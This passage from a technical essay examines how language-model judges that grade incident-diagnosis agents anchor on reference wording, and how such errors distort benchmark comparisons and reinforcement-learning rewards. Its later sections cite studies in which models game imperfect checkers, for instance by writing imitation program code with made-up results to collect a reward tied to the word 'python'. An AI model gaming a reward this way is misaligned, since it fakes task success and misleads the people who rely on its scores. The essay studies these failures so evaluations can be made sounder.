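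Even with both remedies, the score depends on how the record's author divided the incident into causal links. *Load Generator Flood Homepage*, published by the monitoring software company Coroot, describes the flag that probably lies behind Scenario 1. In its version, someone turns on the flag, the load generator floods the homepage, and frontend-proxy slows down and starts failing requests. This version has two links, while ITBench's record has four. Scored strictly against ITBench's record, Coroot's description would match one link at most, depending on whether the grader maps "load generator" to the deployment, the pod or the service. If Coroot's version were the record, answer C would match both links exactly and get full marks, even though the fault and the answer would be the same.

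Even with claim matching, grades therefore remain anchored to the author's selection of claims. An author can weaken this anchoring by marking each claim as required or optional before any agent attempts the incident. For Scenario 1, the required claims would be the changed traffic setting, the flood of requests and the overloaded proxy, in that order. The rollout and the load-generator service would be optional, so an agent would lose no points for mentioning or omitting them. A second engineer who hasn't read the record could write another version, and any claim that appears in only one version would be a good candidate for the optional list. These steps don't help if both engineers miss a contributing fault. An agent that finds it will earn no recall for it, and may lose precision unless somebody checks the claim against the telemetry.

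## Testing a judge for anchoring, and the effect on training

Whichever grading method a benchmark uses, someone has to measure how often the judge makes each kind of error. The usual check, which compares the judge's verdicts with an expert's on a sample of ordinary answers, can miss reference anchoring almost entirely.

### What 95% agreement can hide

Suppose an expert and a judge both grade 100 diagnoses. The expert marks 50 as correct, and 5 of those describe the fault in words unlike the record's. The judge rejects those 5 and makes no other mistakes.

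| Diagnoses | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar wording | 45 | 0 |
| Correct, unfamiliar wording | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong | 0 | 50 |

The two agree on 95% of the diagnoses. Cohen's kappa compares this with the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how often each grader passes an answer. The expert passes 50% and the judge 45%, so chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.50, and

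κ = (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90

This judge is excellent by the usual standards, yet it has rejected every answer like B. A judge can therefore have figures this good and still fail completely on one kind of answer. The example is hypothetical, but its two figures equal those that Clark and colleagues published for SREGym's judge. SREGym's judge may not behave this way, since its five disagreements with the expert could have been of any kind.

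Five answers are also too few to show that a judge doesn't anchor. Even if the judge had accepted all five, its true rejection rate for such answers could be as high as 45% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

Errors do cluster like this in practice. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an audit of a program that checks scientific computing results. Two annotators examined 200 outputs without seeing the program's decisions. The program had wrongly rejected six, all of which represented the right surface with a different mesh of small pieces than the reference.

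### Varying the answer

A tester can check for anchoring by writing answers that vary wording and correctness independently. For each incident, the tester writes variants like A to E, and a sixth that gives D's reversed chain in B's everyday vocabulary. Two engineers who haven't seen the judge's verdicts then decide which variants should pass under the task's instructions. The tester drops any variant the engineers disagree on and has the judge grade the rest.

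Two differences measure the effect of wording:

- wording penalty = pass rate of A − pass rate of B
- wording bonus = pass rate of D − pass rate of D in everyday words

Both are zero for a judge that grades only the causes, but also for one that passes everything, so the tester should report the pass rates too. The rates for C and E show how the judge treats missing detail, which is separate from vocabulary.

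A language model may not reword answers enough for this test. Iakovlev and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to change the wording and structure of their reference summaries as much as possible, but the rewrites still shared far more words with the originals than B does with A. A person can write the variants instead, or the instructions can forbid the record's component names and main verbs.

About 100 incidents is a sensible sample size. If the judge rejects none of 100 answers like B, its true rejection rate is probably below 3%. If it rejects ten, the rate is probably between 5% and 18%. Comparing A and B within each incident makes the test more sensitive. If A passes and B fails in six incidents, and the reverse never happens, the probability of a split that uneven by chance is about 3%. Adding incidents helps more than adding paraphrases, because all the variants for one incident depend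 on the same record.

### Rewording the record

The variant test has a gap. A judge might fail B because it scores informal prose harshly, whatever the record looks like. To separate this from anchoring, the tester keeps the answers fixed and rewrites each record in everyday vocabulary. Engineers confirm that the new record describes the same cause, and the judge grades A and B against both versions. Here are invented pass rates for two judges:

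| Judge and answer | Original record | Everyday record |
|---|---|---|
| First judge, A | 98% | 90% |
| First judge, B | 88% | 97% |
| Second judge, A | 98% | 98% |
| Second judge, B | 88% | 88% |

The likeness effect is the average pass rate when answer and record share a vocabulary, minus the average when they don't. For the first judge this is (98 + 97)/2 − (90 + 88)/2 = 8.5 percentage points, and for the second it is zero. Both judges have the same wording penalty of 10 points against the original record, but only the first is anchored, so rewriting the records wouldn't help the second.

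One of the two controls the test needs is sending the identical prompt twice, because judges sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing has changed. *JudgeSense* (2026) uses this control for 25 judges on four tasks, and rewording the prompt reduced agreement more than repeating it did in almost every case. If 3% of verdicts change on repetition and 8% after rewording, the rewording accounts for about 5 percentage points.

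The other control gives the judge a false record that names a different cause. A judge that ignores the record would do perfectly on the reworded version, but it would also keep passing A when the record contradicts it. The physics judges that Yeadon and colleagues tested would have passed this check, because false solutions sharply lowered their marks for correct answers.

### Running all three kinds of grading on one set

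Reference-guided and claim-matching grading can use the same answers and records with little adaptation. For claim matching, the tester should also save the grader's mapping of names, to check whether a missed name explains any failure of B.

Reference-free grading takes more work to test, because a variant explanation written for the test doesn't come from a real investigation. For a judge of reasoning, the tester can attach the same real investigation log to every variant of an incident. For a repair test, an engineer or a fixed repair agent can carry out the repair each explanation implies, with no other information about the incident. The reworded-record test doesn't apply to either method, but the variant test does.

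The tester should use the same judge model throughout and try several prompts for each kind of grading. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* compared three prompts for judges that split the answer into claims with three for judges of the whole answer. On the ASQA examples, all three whole-answer prompts beat all three claim-splitting prompts with both Claude models tested. One claim-splitting prompt didn't mention completeness, which could have lowered its accuracy, but that doesn't explain why the other two also did worse. The paper also tested a whole-answer judge that filled in the claim-splitting judge's output fields, to separate the effect of the method from that of the format.

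The variant test takes 5,400 gradings with 100 incidents, six variants, three kinds of grading and three repetitions. The model calls for these are affordable, but live repairs are much slower, so a tester might run those on a subset.

### Published tests in other subjects

The largest test of this form is in mathematics. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers in 43 ways, most of which can't change the mathematical meaning, so rejecting one of those is an error. Over 307,420 verdicts, four checking programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. For one program, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures; for example, it would accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop.

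A language model would rarely misjudge an answer because of a full stop, so we can learn little from these rates about judges of explanations. Xin's breakdown by category is more useful. Someone testing incident judges could likewise sort the rejected answers by unfamiliar names, missing detail and skipped links, because each problem needs a different remedy.

*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) reports a smaller test on 33 equivalent rewrites of answers to general questions. Exact matching rejected all 33. Their BLEU similarity to the closest correct reference fell from 97.0 to 69.2. A rule that compares an answer with both correct and incorrect references could still give the right result, because the answer only has to be closer to a correct reference than to an incorrect one.

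The validation of the engineering benchmark *EngiWorld* (2026) is a good model for setting the right verdicts. The task authors labelled alternative and defective solutions before running the checking program, and a second annotator reviewed the labels independently. The program accepted all 85 alternative solutions. The defective ones were empty submissions and reports without the required files, which are much easier to reject than D.

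*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested whether rewriting an agent's reasoning in an unfamiliar form made it harder for language-model judges to find the step where the agent's work went wrong. It found no clear harm. Rewriting the reasoning at that step changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by +1.4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by +0.4, both within the range of chance. Rewriting the previous step, as a control, made no clear difference either. The test covered 285 records, enough to make a loss of more than about 3 points unlikely.

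*SWE-Cycle* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against anchoring. Its judge graded code submissions with and without the reference solution, and test scripts supplied the correct verdicts. Anchoring should make the judge reject more valid alternatives, but the false rejection rate barely changed, from 0.2% without the reference to 0.3% with it. The rate of accepting wrong implementations fell from 14.3% to 8.7%.

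This result may not carry over fully to incidents, because a judge can check code by reading it. One of the paper's examples is also debatable. The researchers present a submission as a valid alternative, but the test script gave it zero. The judge gave it full marks only when it had the reference, and by the standard used for the error rates, those marks were a false acceptance.

For incidents themselves, SLS-Bench's rephrased summaries remain the closest published test.

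### Agents with different writing styles

Because agents write differently, anchoring can lower some agents' scores more than others and distort comparisons between them. Suppose agents X and Y each diagnose 50 of 100 incidents correctly, but X uses unfamiliar wording in 10% of its correct answers and Y in 40%. A judge that rejects all the correct answers with unfamiliar wording gives X a score of 45% and Y a score of 30%. If Y improved to 60 correct diagnoses without changing its style, it would score 36% and still appear worse than X.

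The tester might try to correct the scores using hand-labelled answers from X. The judge passes 90% of X's correct answers, so the tester divides both scores by 0.9. X's score rises to the correct 50%, but Y's rises to only 33.3%. The false gap between the two equally good agents grows from 15 to 16.7 percentage points.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) derives this effect in general and measures it. If the judge's error rates change from one agent to the next, reusing the first agent's rates divides the resulting error by J, the judge's pass rate for correct answers minus its pass rate for wrong ones. J is 0.9 in the example above, but it was far lower in Li's tests on coding agents, where the correction raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

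Those tests covered 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 software issues, with test results as the standard. Three judges each compared 20 pairs of versions, and in eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge found a clear improvement that the test results couldn't establish. The judges were also more likely to accept failures by stronger agents. The average rank correlation between an agent's ability and a judge's tendency to accept its failures, compared with other agents' failures on the same issues, was 0.82.

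This shows that a judge's errors can change even when the judge stays the same, which is enough to distort a comparison. It isn't reference anchoring, because the judges saw no reference solution.

In Li's customer-service data, a stylistic habit reversed a judge's ranking of two models. On retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 percentage points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, measured by the final state of the shop's database. GPT-6 Sol, as the judge, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher. The shop's policy forbids agents to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, and Claude broke this rule in every conversation. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of its rejections of successful Claude conversations and in none of its rejections of successful GPT-4o conversations.

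Those rejections had a basis in the judge's prompt, which asked whether the agent had followed the policy. An incident judge's prompt would usually give no such basis for marking down Y for not writing "flagd-config". In both cases, though, a habit unrelated to the outcome determines which agent looks better.

Li's remedy is to have experts label current answers from both agents on the same tasks. With 80 labelled tasks, statistically combining these labels with the judge's verdicts narrowed the uncertainty by only about 5%, so the judge saved the experts little work.

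An agent's developers can also close the gap by teaching the agent how the records are written. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (Kuvshinova and Jin, 2026) tested a diagnosis agent on ITBench incidents with one fixed judge. On 19 scenarios, the agent's F1 for naming root causes was 0.95 when its prompt included hints about particular kinds of fault and 0.70 when it didn't. An earlier version of the agent had scored 0.68.

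The agent may have learned real diagnostic skill from some of the hints, so the difference doesn't measure anchoring. But in the scenarios where the gain remained without hints, the recorded cause was the fault-injection object itself, which was already visible in the agent's map of the system. An agent that learns to name that object will match the record without learning much about real outages.

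### Learning from the judge's scores

Judges' scores already help to improve incident agents. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (Yang, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM method that learns from ITBench scores. The method represents an investigation as a simplified Markov decision process (MDP), a sequence of states, actions and rewards, called a Digital-Twin MDP. The state records which components the agent considers faulty or affected, and the action is the component it examines next.

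The researchers collected 819 runs on 12 incidents. A judge compared each run with the recorded fault and scored the agent's causal chain from 0 to 100. In one version, they averaged this score with an all-or-nothing score for the root cause. They trained a small neural network to assign a reward to every step, so that higher-scoring runs have larger total rewards. They used these rewards to derive a policy that recommends which component to examine next. The language model itself doesn't change. It receives the recommendations in its prompt, or the policy removes or reorders items in its queue.

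On six test incidents, with 15 runs of each, the agent improved with all three ways of describing components to the policy. The improvement was statistically significant for two of the three.

Yang and colleagues argue that the scores needn't be precise, because the method uses only the ranking of the runs and tolerates noise in it. That is reasonable for random errors, but anchoring would consistently place runs that match the record's wording above equally good runs that don't.

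The harm is probably limited here because the policy chooses components and never writes an explanation, so it can't learn to copy phrases. It could still learn to visit the kinds of component that often appear in the records. Seven of the 12 training incidents came from the fault-injection tool Chaos Mesh and four from feature flags. The final evaluation also used ITBench's judging protocol, so any preference the policy learned from the scores would be counted as an improvement.

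### One update with an anchored judge

Training the language model directly on the verdicts would let wording through. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a high reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rest of its group:

advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

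A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at Scenario 1. Four are correct, but only two of those use the record's wording. An anchored judge gives these two a reward of 1 and the other six 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the normalized rewards are (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 for those two attempts and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 for the rest. The last column of the table adds a false acceptance, where a wrong attempt that resembles D also earns 1.

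| Attempts | Accurate judge | Anchored judge | Anchored judge that also passes D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, record's wording | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| 2 correct, other wording | +1.00 | −0.58 | −0.77 |
| 1 wrong, like D | −1.00 | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| 3 other wrong attempts | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.77 |

With the anchored judge, the training update discourages correct answers that are worded differently from the reference exactly as much as it discourages wrong ones. When the judge wrongly accepts an explanation that reverses the causal chain, the update rewards that explanation and discourages a correct diagnosis.

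On a hard incident, only one of the eight attempts may be correct. If the judge rejects it for its wording, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group.

### False rejections in training

This loss of signal happens in mathematics. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a rule-based program that compares a model's final answer with a reference. Of 226,000 responses that the program marked wrong, 38.5% were correct according to two language models. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and agreed with the language models on all but one. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, and incident explanations are written almost entirely in ordinary language.

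During training on difficult problems, the program wrongly rejected about 20% of all attempts. Early in training, it rejected every attempt on 50% of the problems, although only 35% had no correct attempt. The model therefore got no credit for solving about one problem in seven.

Xu and colleagues added a small language model to recheck rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in their survey, *Checking the Checkers*, that this raised final accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points. That is a modest gain for repairing so many errors, which suggests that training can tolerate many false rejections.

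### How much error training tolerates

Studies of random error partly support this. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the direction of learning depends on J, the same difference between pass rates that Li used. Learning slows as J falls, stops at 0 and reverses below it. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports experiments on programming tasks in which researchers flipped some of the test results. Flipping up to 15% of results for whole groups of attempts lowered the best reward by less than 2 points, according to Gupta and Joshi, but flipping 10% for individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

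The judge in the kappa example passes 45 of the 50 correct answers and no wrong ones, so its J is 0.9, which makes it harmless by this measure. But this J is an average over answers in familiar words, for which J is 1, and answers in unfamiliar words, for which J is 0. An agent that starts out writing only in unfamiliar words would learn nothing from this judge. In the experiments with flipped results, the researchers drew new errors each time a task came up, and they note that they did not model persistent blind spots.

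In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected correct answers written with a common formatting symbol. The models first stopped using the symbol and then learned the arithmetic, and they ended up about as accurate as when trained with a perfect checker. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

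An incident agent would probably adapt in the same way, by learning the record's vocabulary. That isn't disastrous if its diagnoses stay correct, although an engineer may prefer its earlier explanations. Its score would rise during training partly because its style had changed. The agent can also adapt only if some of its attempts earn a reward. Egashira and colleagues point out that a model can't learn a domain if the checker rejects everything in it, and this could happen to an agent if the records are written in terms it never uses.

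False acceptance is more dangerous because the agent can learn to cause it. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The models wrote imitation program code with made-up results, rather than simply inserting the word, because "python" usually appeared in code.

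Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether answers containing the rewarded feature start out better or worse than average. The record's vocabulary is probably closer to the "Certainly" case, since an agent that names flagd-config has often found something relevant. Rewarding that vocabulary would then stall the agent's progress before making the agent worse. An agent that learned to list the benchmark's most common components in every answer would be closer to the "python" case.

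Some persistent false acceptances do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) concerns programming tasks whose tests always accept certain wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that training on these tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but didn't affect accuracy on new tasks, and that the models never learned to produce more of the wrong programs that passed. From 58 studies, they conclude that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the model can find and repeat the errors. They found no training studies of agents that use tools to work through long tasks, so predictions about incident agents rest on studies of mathematics and short programs.

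Occasional accurate grading can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at every tenth training step, which mostly restored the accuracy lost with "Certainly". With "python", they needed the checker at every second step to prevent the collapse. In most cases, the models kept the rewarded habit alongside correct reasoning. For incidents, engineers or tests that reset the suspected cause could provide accurate grades, but both take far more work than checking arithmetic.

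Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, because those answers change. For an incident agent, engineers could grade a fixed number of new answers at both points, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the tester could compute each answer's word overlap with its record. If the judge's score and the overlap both rise while the engineers' pass rate stays flat, the agent has mostly learned to write like the records.
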